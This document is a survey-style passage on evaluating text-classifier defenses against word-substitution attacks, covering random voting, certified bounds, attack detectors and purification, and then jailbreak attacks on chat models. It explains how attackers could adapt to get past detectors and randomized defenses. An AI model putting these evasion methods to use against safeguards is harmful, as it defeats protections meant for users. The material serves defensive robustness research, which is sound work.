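An evaluator could easily test whether overconfidence explains the FreeLB++ model's higher accuracy under attack. They would measure the model's average confidence, calibrate the model on unaltered news items, and repeat TextFooler with the same substitution set and limits. If accuracy under attack fell from 51.5% to near the undefended model's 19.1%, the added robustness would be only apparent. If it stayed near 51.5%, the test would rule out overconfidence.

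## Voting over random copies of the input

A defense can also hide its confidence by counting votes. SAFER and RanMASK, two of the eleven defenses in the benchmark described earlier, classify many randomly altered copies of each input and combine the results. Li and colleagues tried both averaging the copies' logits and counting their votes. For SAFER on AG News, switching from averaging to voting raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%, while accuracy on unaltered text stayed at 94.3%.

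### Random synonyms and random masks

SAFER replaces words in each copy with random choices from a list of synonyms. RanMASK hides a fixed share of the words. Suppose an attacker has changed three words in a news item, and the classifier makes a mistake only when all three are visible. If RanMASK hides 90% of the words, each changed word stays visible in about one copy in ten, so all three are visible in only about one copy in a thousand. SAFER may instead replace one of the attacker's words with a less harmful synonym.

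Li and colleagues used 100 copies of each AG News text. Averaging sums the copies' logits for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Voting gives each copy one vote for its top class, and the attacker sees the vote shares as the model's confidence. Undefended BERT scored 19.1% under the same attack.

| Defense | Accuracy under TextFooler, averaged logits | Accuracy under TextFooler, votes | Difference (points) |
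|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% | 46.8 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% | 47.1 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% | 10.0 |

(The paper also gives results for TextBugger, but some of them duplicate figures for other attacks or defenses, so they are left out here.)

### Why a unanimous vote blocks the search

Suppose a sports story has an average logit gap of 2 between "sports" and "business", with a standard deviation of 0.2 across copies. All 100 copies vote for "sports". One substitution alone lowers the average gap to 1.2, and another alone lowers it to 0.6. An attack with access to the averaged logits would keep either one. But after either substitution alone, the vote is still almost certain to be unanimous or very close to it, so a greedy search that relies on votes gets no useful signal and never tries the two together. Together they would lower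 the gap to −0.2, and about 84 of the 100 copies would vote for "business".

Li and colleagues give the same explanation, noting that small random changes to the input produce almost unanimous votes. The explanation also fits the smaller difference for RanMASK with 90% of words hidden. Those copies share few visible words, so their votes differ more often, and a harmful substitution can shift some of them.

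Voting therefore has much the same effect as extreme overconfidence, but calibration can't undo it. Li and colleagues expect voting to help in practice, because an attack is harder when the attacker sees only votes, but they recommend averaged logits for research that aims to show a method's robustness. An undefended BERT model that returned only its predicted label would also give TextFooler no scores to guide its search, and they did not include one for comparison. Some or most of the 47-point differences could come from hiding the scores, which is possible with any model.

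### How an attacker could adapt

An attacker with a copy of the model can run the search on the version that averages logits and submit the resulting texts to the version that votes. The two versions use the same classifier and usually agree, so many of these texts should fool both. If nearly all of them did, SAFER's accuracy with voting would fall from 78.6% to near 31.8%. Li and colleagues do not report this test.

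An attacker without a copy of the model can query each text several times and average the results. This helps when the votes are split and the random copies add noise. If 90% of all possible copies would vote for "sports", the share among 100 copies varies from query to query with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. A substitution that lowers the true share by one point is invisible in a single query. To measure the difference to within half a point (one standard error), the attacker needs about 75 queries for each of the two texts. Three or four queries each are enough to measure a five-point drop to within two and a half points.

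The benchmark's query budget limits how many times an attacker can repeat each query. TextFooler used an average of 350 queries per text against SAFER on AG News, so repeating each one ten times would take 3,500, while the budget averages 2,200. A fixed budget can therefore favor random defenses, even though each query also takes the defender a lot of computation, because it has to classify 100 copies.

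Averaging does little to help the attacker when the vote is nearly unanimous. If one copy in 10,000 votes for the wrong class, the attacker needs about 100 queries to see one such vote. A label-only attack avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on small drops in confidence. It can replace many words at random until the label flips, then restore the original words one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. Finally, it can swap the remaining replacements for closer synonyms. LBA is a label-only attack, and its success kept rising with the query budget, so a test with few queries could underestimate it.

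The evaluator also has to decide whether the attacker may resubmit the same text. If a randomized classifier gets an altered text wrong 10% of the time, an attacker who submits it once will probably fail, but one who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A spammer can send 20 messages, while a job applicant may get only one try.

### What the attacks on three random defenses faced

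Published tests of three other random defenses differ in whether the attack had to deal with the randomness at all:

| Defense | Did the attack query the random model during its search? | Did the attack average repeated queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Random Substitution Encoding | Yes | Not reported |
| Random Perturbations Defense | No | Not applicable |
| RSMI | Yes | Not reported, though the model averaged its own copies |

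Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, swapped random synonyms into each text during training and again at every prediction. They attacked the randomized model directly. On IMDB, the defense raised a small recurrent network's accuracy under the WordNet-based attack PWWS from 26.3% to 82.2%.

They also ran a weak label-only attack that inserts random synonyms until the prediction changes. Against the undefended network, it left 80.6% accuracy, so using the model's scores let PWWS lower accuracy by a further 54 percentage points. Against the defended network, it left 83.1%, and PWWS lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points more. The training may have removed the weaknesses that PWWS exploits, or the random synonyms may have made the scores that guide it too noisy. Averaging several queries per text would help distinguish these explanations.

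Swenor and Kalita (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, used a replay test, in which they attacked an undefended BERT model on 100 IMDB reviews per attack (77 for one of the seven attacks) and then gave the altered reviews to their defense. The defense makes seven copies of every sentence, applies five random changes to each copy, such as correcting a spelling or dropping a word, and takes a majority vote. It raised accuracy on reviews altered by TextFooler from 1% to 83.2%, above the 80% reported for unaltered reviews without the defense.

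The defended predictions apparently came from a different sentiment model than the one under attack. Changing the model could alone have fixed many of the errors, and the paper does not report how well the second model did on the altered reviews without random changes. The result also depends heavily on the settings. On reviews altered by BAE, accuracy was 79% with seven copies per sentence but 50% with ten, although a majority vote should normally become steadier as copies are added. The paper's mathematical argument assumes that an attacker changes words at random, whereas these attacks select changes to do the most damage.

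The third defense, RSMI, had a better test. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, add random noise inside the model and hide a few words that have a strong influence on its prediction. RSMI normally takes a vote, but for the main evaluation they averaged logits in its final stage so that the attacks could still see useful scores. They ran the attacks without the benchmark's extra limits. On AG News with BERT, TextFooler left this accuracy:

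| Model | Accuracy under TextFooler | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 16.8% | 330 |
| SAFER | 46.3% | 447 |
| RSMI, averaged logits | 63.2% | 503 |
| RSMI, votes | 85.4% | 572 |

Voting added 22.2 points here and between 8.5 and 22.4 points across the paper's datasets and models. Readers can separate this effect from the rest of the gain only because of the decision to average logits.

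Even the 63.2% may partly reflect interference with the attack's search. Moon and colleagues credit part of RSMI's robustness to a two-stage sampling procedure that makes it harder for an attack to find which changes would help. On AG News with RoBERTa, accuracy under TextFooler was 74.1% with this procedure and 64% without it. A gain from hindering the search may disappear when the attacker averages the results of repeated queries.

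Moon and colleagues' test of random masking supports this concern. They trained a model on texts with randomly hidden words and varied the number of copies it averaged for each prediction. With one hidden word per copy, attack success rose from 86.65% with one copy to 97.95% with five and 100% with fifty. With four hidden words, it rose from 65.34% with one copy to 82.64% with fifty. They conclude that random masking was robust largely because it obscured the search. An attacker could get a similarly steady signal by repeating queries, although the comparison is inexact because averaging more copies also changes the model under attack.

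In another test, RSMI made 1,000 repeated predictions on the texts that had fooled it. In each run, it classified most of them correctly. Many of the attack's recorded successes therefore depended on which random copies the model happened to draw, so an evaluator should report how often a text fools the model as well as whether it did so once.

### How a vote margin can guarantee a prediction

All the scores so far depend on how well an attack searches. Certification instead proves that no change within a stated set can alter the prediction. It gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy against that set of changes, while the best known attack gives an upper bound.

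In this example, the defense makes a copy by deleting each word of the input independently with a probability of 90%. Of all possible copies of a sports story, 80% vote for "sports". Suppose an attacker replaces one word. The defense deletes the word at that position in 90% of copies, so the attack doesn't affect them. Only the other 10% can change their votes. In the worst case, all of them switch from "sports" to another class, which leaves "sports" with 70%.

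If the attacker replaces r words, the share of copies that lose all of them is 0.9^r, so the share for "sports" is at least

0.8 − (1 − 0.9^r).

| Words replaced | Copies that contain none of them | Lowest possible share for "sports" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 61.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 45.6% |

"Sports" keeps its majority after any three replacements, whichever words the attacker chooses and however many queries the search uses. The guarantee does not cover a fourth replacement, though an attack may still fail. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) prove a bound that has this form when the deletion rate is fixed, apart from a correction that is typically below one in ten million. Their bound also covers added and removed words. For example, an added word is deleted from 90% of copies, so "sports" keeps at least 0.9 × 80%, or 72%,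 of the vote.

Nobody can classify every possible copy, so the defender estimates the vote share from a sample. If the model labels 3,200 of 4,000 copies "sports", the true share is at least about 79% with 95% confidence, which is still enough to guarantee the result against three replacements. If it labels 80 of 100 copies "sports", the lower limit is about 72%, and the guarantee covers only two replacements.

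The argument works only if each copy has one vote. It fails for averaged logits, because one copy with an extreme logit could outweigh the others. Voting can therefore provide a guarantee as well as block a search, but the guarantee requires hiding or deleting most of the text. If RanMASK hides only 5% of the words, a changed word appears in 95% of the copies. Even if the vote was unanimous before the change, the original class is then guaranteed only 5% of the votes, so this argument cannot certify robustness to even a single replacement. It therefore doesn't guarantee the increase from 21.5% to 68.6% for RanMASK with 5% masking.

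### What the certified sets leave out

A guarantee covers only the changes in its stated set. According to Li and colleagues, every certified text defense they reviewed except RanMASK assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. SAFER's guarantee therefore does not cover a good synonym missing from its list. Guarantees based on deletion or masking cover any replacement word, including opposites. If three replacements turn a favorable review into a hostile one, a certificate for three replacements guarantees that the model keeps the old label, which is now wrong.

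A certificate for shifted word vectors leaves a different gap. For random noise with standard deviation σ, the prediction stays the same within a distance of

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)),

where p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two leading classes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.2 and a lead of 99% to 1%, R is 0.47. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "perfect" and "spotless" were 0.5 apart, so this guarantee would not cover even one swap between them. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ensures that an attacked text stays within RSMI's certified distance.

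Text-CRS (2023) has a similar limit. It certifies predictions against reordered words and bounded shifts in the embedding space, but Huang and colleagues argue that certificates of this kind typically don't cover even one word insertion, deletion or replacement.

AdaptDel does cover these edits. It deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can lose more words and still remain recognizable. With a minimum deletion rate of 90%, it gave these results for RoBERTa:

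| Dataset | Average words | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, AdaptDel | Average number of certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (five ratings) | 134 | 69.25% | 56.98% | 0.99 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.48% | 87.99% | 2.86 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 98.02% | 97.73% | 6.25 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.16% | 97.88% | 5.65 |

(One of the paper's tables appears to mislabel the IMDB and SpamAssassin rows. The labels here follow a second table with the same AdaptDel figures.)

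On IMDB, the average guarantee covers about 1% of the words, while TextFooler changed 6.1% of them in the original tests against BERT. The certificate would therefore rule out few of TextFooler's attacks there. Raising the minimum deletion rate to 95% extends the guarantee to 4.26 edits but lowers clean accuracy to 85.25%.

The paper's abstract reports certified sets up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods. An edit can involve any word at any position, so each additional edit enlarges the set by roughly seven orders of magnitude. The improvement therefore amounts to about four or five more edits. Huang and colleagues describe edit distance as a stand-in for changes that preserve meaning, but a harmless paraphrase can differ from the original in 20 words and lie far outside the certified set.

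### Random deletion compared with FreeLB

Huang and colleagues also attacked AdaptDel and a model trained with FreeLB, the embedding-space method, on 200 texts per dataset. The accuracies under attack were:

| Attack | IMDB: AdaptDel | IMDB: FreeLB | SpamAssassin: AdaptDel | SpamAssassin: FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 48.5% | 10.0% | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 57.5% | 6.0% | 94.0% | 57.5% |
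| DeepWordBug | 54.0% | 48.5% | 94.5% | 79.5% |
| BAE | 66.0% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| CLARE | 66.5% | 73.5% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

AdaptDel does much better than FreeLB under TextFooler and BERT-Attack, but slightly worse under BAE and CLARE. On LUN, the gap under TextFooler is much smaller, at 95.5% versus 90.0%.

The test conditions may have favored AdaptDel. An attack that reached 3,000 queries or two hours without success counted as a failure. AdaptDel classifies 100 copies for every query, so attacks on it run much more slowly and are more likely to hit the time limit. The paper does not report timeouts separately or specify whether the attacks received vote shares or averaged scores. If they received vote shares, part of AdaptDel's lead could come from the same effect that raised SAFER from 31.8% to 78.6%. By contrast, FreeLB makes a single, repeatable prediction, which gives an attack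 a clear signal.

FreeLB also scored low under TextFooler in tests by Moon and colleagues. On AG News, it raised BERT's accuracy under this attack from 16.8% to 24.4% but left RoBERTa's unchanged at 23.9%. On IMDB, three RoBERTa models trained with FreeLB from different random seeds scored between 0.23% and 17.3%, compared with 0.5% without a defense. Moon and colleagues left out FreeLB++, the version with larger shifts, because of a reproducibility problem reported on its code page.

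A fairer comparison would run the same label-only attack on both kinds of model, with enough queries to average out the randomness and no time limit that penalizes slow defenses. It would also include an undefended model that returns only a label, to show how much robustness comes from hiding the scores.

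## Defenses that detect or rewrite attacked text

A detector flags texts that seem to have been attacked, so the system can reject them or send them to a person. Purification rewrites every text, usually with a language model, and classifies the rewritten versions. Both defenses can do very well in a replay test, which uses examples saved from an attack on the classifier alone, but they can do much worse when the attack searches for texts that fool the whole system, including the defense.

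### What an adaptive attack has to achieve

Let f be the classifier, y the correct label and x′ the altered text. If a detector D guards the classifier, the attacker needs

f(x′) ≠ y and D(x′) = "not attacked".

Purification makes N rewritten copies, R₁(x′) to R_N(x′), and usually adds up the classifier's scores for each class c. The attacker then needs

argmax_c Σ_i f_c(R_i(x′)) ≠ y.

The error must survive the rewriting, and the classifier's answer for x′ itself no longer matters. The attack constraints apply in both cases.

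*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the details of the classifier, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if everything about it is public. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) gives the attacker the probabilities from both the classifier and the detector.

*Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) proposes classifying samples of a text. It points out that a website would easily notice hundreds of nearly identical queries, so its attacker practices on a local copy of the classifier and submits only the final text. The paper tests attackers who don't know about the sampling and attackers who add it to their local copy. Saved adversarial examples are a fair test only if the attacker doesn't know about the defense.

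### How a success rate of 84.99% became 3.93%

Hauser and colleagues, whose human ratings led them to reject most attacks as invalid, also proposed a defense. They first retrain the classifier on texts in which up to 40% of the words that matter most to the prediction are replaced with random words whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the originals. When the retrained model classifies a new text, a post-processing step makes eight copies, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each with the same kind of substitutes, and adds up the logits.

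| Defense | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: TextFooler's success rate | Yelp: clean accuracy | Yelp: TextFooler's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57% | 84.99% | 97.31% | 90.47% |
| Retraining | 94.82% | 52.37% | 97.10% | 29.79% |
| Post-processing | 87.89% | 10.32% | 94.50% | 6.07% |
| Both | 93.84% | 3.93% | 96.59% | 4.37% |

They did not run the attack again against the full procedure. According to an appendix, post-processing corrected 92.49% of TextFooler's successful texts on AG News, which gives

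52.37% × (1 − 0.9249) = 3.93%.

The same calculation reproduces the 4.37% on Yelp. TextFooler therefore searched against the retrained classifier alone, and the researchers post-processed its successful texts afterward. They leave an attack on the whole system to future work, but expect it would still be difficult because the attacker could rely less on its search.

The 52.37% figure probably comes from a fresh attack on the retrained model. In the same paper, the attack succeeded 95.12% of the time against a Yelp model trained on TextFooler's saved examples, more often than against the undefended model. That could hardly happen if the researchers had only replayed texts that fooled the undefended model.

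An attacker who knows about the post-processing can still submit the saved texts, so an adaptive attack should achieve at least roughly 3.93%. The defense also used the attacker's word vectors and always set its similarity threshold to match the attacker's. In the benchmark of eleven defenses, this kind of knowledge about the attacker accounted for much of the apparent benefit of several methods.

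Retraining took about five and a half hours on AG News, compared with 160 hours for adversarial training with freshly attacked texts, but adversarial training lowered TextFooler's success rate further, to 34.54%. On Yelp, the success rate was 29.79% after retraining and 59.52% after adversarial training, although Hauser and colleagues stopped the adversarial training there before it had converged.

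Saved attack texts are easy to correct because a greedy attack stops as soon as the prediction changes. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) gives the example of a story about web browsers that a classifier labelled science and technology with 99.0% confidence. TextFooler changed the label to world news, but with only 54.2% confidence. A few random substitutions can easily restore the original label of such a text. In Hauser and colleagues' tests, even hiding a random 5% of the words corrected 63% of saved AG News attacks on average.

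### Detecting attacks by word frequency

Attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, built a detector, FGWS, on this tendency. When PWWS attacked a RoBERTa classifier for IMDB reviews, the words it removed had typically appeared about 1,000 times in the training data, and their replacements about 80 times. (These figures convert the paper's average logarithms into counts.)

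FGWS replaces each word whose frequency is below a chosen threshold with its most common synonym or near neighbor, if that word is more common than the original. It then classifies the new text and flags the input if the model's confidence in the label it first predicted has fallen by more than a limit γ.

For example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa classified as negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed the two rare words back to "smart" and "sweet". RoBERTa then classified the review as positive with 99.9% confidence, so its confidence in "negative" dropped by about 56 percentage points.

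Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of the unaltered validation texts. They compared it with DISP, an earlier detector that uses one BERT model to find altered words and another to restore them. The table shows the shares of successful attacks that each detected:

| Dataset | Attack | FGWS | DISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic | 81.5% | 70.4% |
| IMDB | PWWS | 76.4% | 66.2% |
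| SST-2 | Genetic | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 65.6% | 59.6% |

FGWS wrongly flagged about 9% of unaltered test texts on IMDB and 11% to 12% on SST-2. These rates are high for a system that receives few attacks. If PWWS had altered 100 of 10,000 reviews, FGWS would flag 76 of the altered reviews and about 920 ordinary ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. With the false-alarm rate set to 1% or 5%, FGWS detected 33.6% to 90.0% of attacks on IMDB and 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the setting and the attack.

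All of these attacks queried the classifier without FGWS. An attacker who knew about FGWS could avoid words below its frequency threshold. FGWS would then replace none of the attacker's words and could react only to rare words already in the original text. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues tried restricting the attacks to replacements as common as the original words. This substantially weakened the attacks because they had fewer candidates to choose from, but the researchers describe the experiments as preliminary and leave open whether FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeed.

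### The same detectors under a fresh attack

Wang, Xiong and He first tested the FGWS detector on saved texts from attacks on a small convolutional network for AG News. They then let the attacks query the network and detector together. They ran the same two tests on their own detector, RS&V, which makes 25 copies of each text, replaces 60% of the words in each copy with random synonyms, and adds up the network's logits across the copies. It flags the text if the prediction from the summed logits differs from the original prediction.

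The table shows accuracy after each detector has tried to restore the correct label:

| Attack | No defense | FGWS: saved texts | FGWS: fresh attack | RS&V: saved texts | RS&V: fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| SememePSO | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 24.8% or 34.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
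| HLA (label-only) | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

(The paper gives two different figures for the undefended network under TextFooler, probably because of a typing error.)

FGWS seems to add 38.7 points of accuracy on saved PWWS texts, but it adds only 8.3 against a fresh PWWS attack. Wang, Xiong and He suggest that the attacks switched to common words. These were standard attacks, not adapted to FGWS, so an attack that deliberately avoided rare words might be even more effective.

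RS&V barely loses any accuracy, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. It always outputs the label with the highest combined score, so it classifies much like SAFER with averaged logits. In the benchmark of eleven defenses, SAFER scored at most 46.6% under TextFooler on AG News, compared with 85.0% for RS&V here. The models and attack settings differ, but RS&V also uses a quarter as many copies, which makes its scores noisier. Wang, Xiong and He attribute its resistance to uncertainty that makes the search harder, but they do not report an attack that averages repeated queries to remove this noise.

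### Detecting attacks inside the classifier

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, look for unusual texts in the vectors that a classifier computes just before its final decision. For BERT, each text produces a vector z of 768 numbers. Their detector, RDE, compresses these vectors to 100 dimensions and describes the training texts of each class k by their mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k, a matrix that records how the dimensions vary together. The density at z is then proportional to

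exp(−½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)),

which falls as z moves away from the typical texts of the class. RDE flags texts where the density is low. It leaves outliers out of the estimates of μ_k and Σ_k, because a few odd training texts could otherwise distort them. Together, the compression and the removal of outliers raised the detection rate for TextFooler on IMDB from 86.3% to 96.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

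These results again come from saved attacks on the bare classifier. But Yoo, Jang and colleagues also tested attackers who know that RDE relies on the classifier's vectors. These attacks keep replacing words after the label changes, until the text looks more like a normal example of the wrong class. The table gives the area under the curve, which summarizes detection across all false-alarm rates. A perfect detector scores 100, and guessing scores 50.

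| Attack on IMDB | RDE: ordinary attack | RDE: stronger attack | FGWS: ordinary attack | FGWS: stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on BERT | 97.7 | 94.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| TextFooler on RoBERTa | 98.6 | 92.9 | 88.0 | 90.5 |
| PWWS on BERT | 95.2 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 92.2 |
| PWWS on RoBERTa | 97.2 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 95.3 |

RDE loses about 3 to 6 points. This loss may be larger than it looks, because RDE's detection rate was 96.6% when its area was 97.7 but 87.8% when its area was 95.2. A drop of two or three points can therefore mean missing one attack in eight instead of one in thirty. FGWS improves because the stronger attacks replace more words, leaving more replacements to detect. Adjusting the classifier with 80 previously detected examples recovered some of RDE's loss.

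The attacker in this test didn't query the density score. Yoo, Jang and colleagues accept that someone with full access to the model could easily evade RDE by attacking that score directly. They approximate this attacker by continuing the search until the classifier is completely wrong. The resulting texts evade RDE but contain more grammar errors and are less similar to the originals, so the researchers argue that people or other detectors would notice them. The paper doesn't test an attack that optimizes the density score, which might need fewer changes.

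### Masking words and filling them in again

Purification began with images, where a defense adds random noise to a picture and then uses a generative model to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) adapted the idea to text. The defense makes ten copies of the input, replaces random words in each with blanks, inserts extra blanks, and uses BERT to fill them all in. It then averages the classifier's confidences over the copies.

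They ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack against the complete system, and the attacks could see its averaged confidences. They limited the attacks to 12 candidates per word, or allowed about 50. TextFooler's words needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and the sentence threshold was 0.5 on AG News and 0.7 on IMDB. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack:

| Dataset | Attack | Candidates per word | No defense | FreeLB | Purification |
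|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 12 | 20.4% | 30.2% | 81.5% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 50 | 2.8% | 7.3% | 51.0% |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 12 | 18.5% | 30.4% | 76.7% |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 48 | 3.2% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 12 | 32.8% | 40.1% | 61.5% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 50 | 19.4% | 20.1% | 34.9% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 12 | 34.3% | 34.2% | 49.7% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 48 | 14.1% | 8.5% | 22.5% |

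The gains are large on IMDB but smaller on AG News. In every case, accuracy falls sharply when the attack has more candidates. Clean accuracy drops by only one or two points.

The full system also includes embedding-space adversarial training. In a separate test with 12 candidates per word, adding this training raised accuracy from 76% to 86% under TextFooler and from 67% to 77% under BERT-Attack. This suggests that embedding-space training can strengthen another defense, but the test used only 100 IMDB reviews, so part of the 10-point gain could be chance.

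Li, Song and Qiu found that making more copies didn't improve accuracy under attack. They suspect that more copies smooth the scores, which helps the attacker see small differences between substitutions. If so, some of the protection comes from noise that an attacker could average out.

### MaskPure and the choice of output

Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, use separate models for filling in words and for classification. They train the word-filling model on texts from the same dataset, skip adversarial training, hide 30% of the words and make eleven copies. They also generated new attack texts for each version of the defense. On AG News, accuracy under attack depended heavily on what the system returned:

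| Attack | No defense | Averaged scores | Vote shares | Winning label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, 12 candidates | 29.5% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 85.8% |
| TextFooler, 50 candidates | 16.5% | 53.5% | 69.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 37.1% | 68.9% | 79.2% | 87.8% |

With 50 candidates, returning only the winning label instead of averaged scores adds 30.5 points. Much of this gain probably comes from hiding the scores that guide a greedy search, as with voting in SAFER and RanMASK. Gietz and Kalita draw a similar conclusion and call for attacks that can cope with majority votes.

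The choice of output also affects how MaskPure compares with Li, Song and Qiu's system. Gietz and Kalita report that MaskPure leads by over 25% under TextFooler with 12 candidates, but this compares its 85.8% for winning labels with the other system's 61.5% for averaged scores. When both systems average their scores, MaskPure leads by 2.4 points on AG News. It trails on IMDB, at 73.0% compared with 81.5%, although Gietz and Kalita used only 100 reviews. MaskPure's lead is larger on AG News with 50 candidates, at 53.5% compared with 34.9%.

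Gietz and Kalita also report that at least half of the AG News texts had a guarantee against one changed word when the defense hid 30% of the words. It is unclear how they obtained this result, because one changed word stays visible in 70% of the copies. The paper's formula therefore secures at most 30% of the vote for the original class, which is too little for a guarantee.

### How an error could survive rewriting

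An attacker can make an error more likely to survive the defense by changing more words than are needed to fool the undefended classifier. Suppose an attack on a news item needs four harmful substitutions to change the label, and the defense hides each word with a probability of 30% and always replaces hidden words with harmless ones. With only four substitutions, all of them remain in 0.7⁴ = 24% of the copies, so most copies still get the right label. With six substitutions, any four of which are enough, at least four remain in 74% of the copies, and the error survives.

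The extra changes make the text less likely to be valid, so this kind of defense does make valid attacks harder to produce. In one example from Li, Song and Qiu, TextFooler rewrote an IMDB review until it contained phrases such as "oils can not last endless", and the system with purification still classified it correctly.

An adaptive attack would look for more efficient ways to succeed, such as averaging repeated queries, using a beam search, or preferring substitutions that BERT tends to put back when it fills in the blanks. The published tests of both purification systems used ordinary attacks, which could query the whole system but did not adapt their search to the rewriting.

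| Defense | What the attack queried in the main results | Strongest known test of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues' post-processing | Retrained classifier only | None |
| DISP | Bare classifier | None |
| FGWS | Bare classifier | Ordinary attacks; most of the gain disappears |
| RDE | Bare classifier | An adjusted attack that does not query the detector |
| RS&V | Bare classifier | Ordinary attacks; little change |
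| Text Adversarial Purification | Whole system, with scores | Ordinary attacks |
| MaskPure | Whole system | Ordinary attacks |

Wang, Xiong and He left DISP out of their fresh attacks because running its extra models for every query would have taken too much computation. The detector in *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023), which wrongly flags only about 2% of ordinary texts, also has no known adaptive test.

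### Detectors that rely on bad substitutions

*The Best Defense is Attack* explains its detector's success partly by the grammar errors and misused words that attackers introduce. A detector of this kind benefits from loose attack constraints, because these allow the odd words that it looks for. Yoo, Jang and colleagues' results for saved attacks on BERT show what happens when TextFooler gives way to TFAdjusted, the version with strict similarity limits. They also tested perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text. All the figures are detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 10%:

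| Dataset | Detector | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Perplexity | 48.7% | 24.5% | 27.0% |
| IMDB | FGWS | 84.6% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| IMDB | RDE | 96.6% | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| AG News | Perplexity | 75.7% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| AG News | FGWS | 82.4% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| AG News | RDE | 95.8% | 98.2% | 96.6% |

Perplexity misses about three quarters of TFAdjusted's texts on IMDB, and FGWS misses more than a quarter. RDE does slightly better than before, perhaps because it doesn't depend on strange words. A strict attack that barely changes the label leaves the text near the boundary between classes, where RDE finds few ordinary examples. That would also explain why RDE does worse when the attack continues past the boundary.

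Strict limits still protect the system overall, because far fewer attacks succeed. Morris and colleagues' success rates on IMDB, combined with FGWS's detection rates, imply that attacks succeed undetected on about 13% of inputs for TextFooler and 4% for TFAdjusted.

The detection rates do not show how many valid adversarial examples the detectors miss. By Hauser and colleagues' strict estimate, only about 4% of TextFooler's successes keep the meaning of every word. A detector that missed all of those and caught 88% of the rest would have a detection rate of about 84.6%, which is what FGWS scored on IMDB. Results on TFAdjusted's texts don't show how many valid examples are missed either, because many of those texts contain wrong word endings instead of good synonyms.

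Attacks also do not need rare words. On Yelp, the median replacement word from BERT-Attack appeared 3,398 times in Hauser and colleagues' training data, compared with 19 times for TextFooler, so FGWS would find far fewer rare words to replace. None of these detection papers includes human ratings of which attacked texts are valid, which an evaluator would need in order to report detection rates for valid texts separately.

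## Embedding-trained chat models under token-level attacks

The defenses described so far protect classifiers, which choose one label from a short list. A chat model writes a reply, and an attacker tries to make it comply with harmful requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Since 2024, researchers have used embedding-space adversarial training on chat models too. This training greatly lowered the success rates of some standard token-level attacks, but in later tests, other attacks still made many of these models give harmful replies to most requests.

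### What the attacker no longer has to preserve

A word-substitution attack has to preserve the meaning or label of an existing text, but someone attacking a chat model has no such text. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) treats prompts as triggers for harmful replies, not as inputs whose meaning must be preserved. A prompt that contains nonsense can still succeed, so similarity thresholds and human ratings of meaning are mostly irrelevant.

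For chat models, the validity requirement applies to the reply, which must be harmful and answer the original request. Automated judges usually decide whether it meets both conditions. Some evaluators also limit how unnatural the prompt may look.

Attack success rate here means the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful reply. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%, so evaluators also count how many harmless requests it answers.

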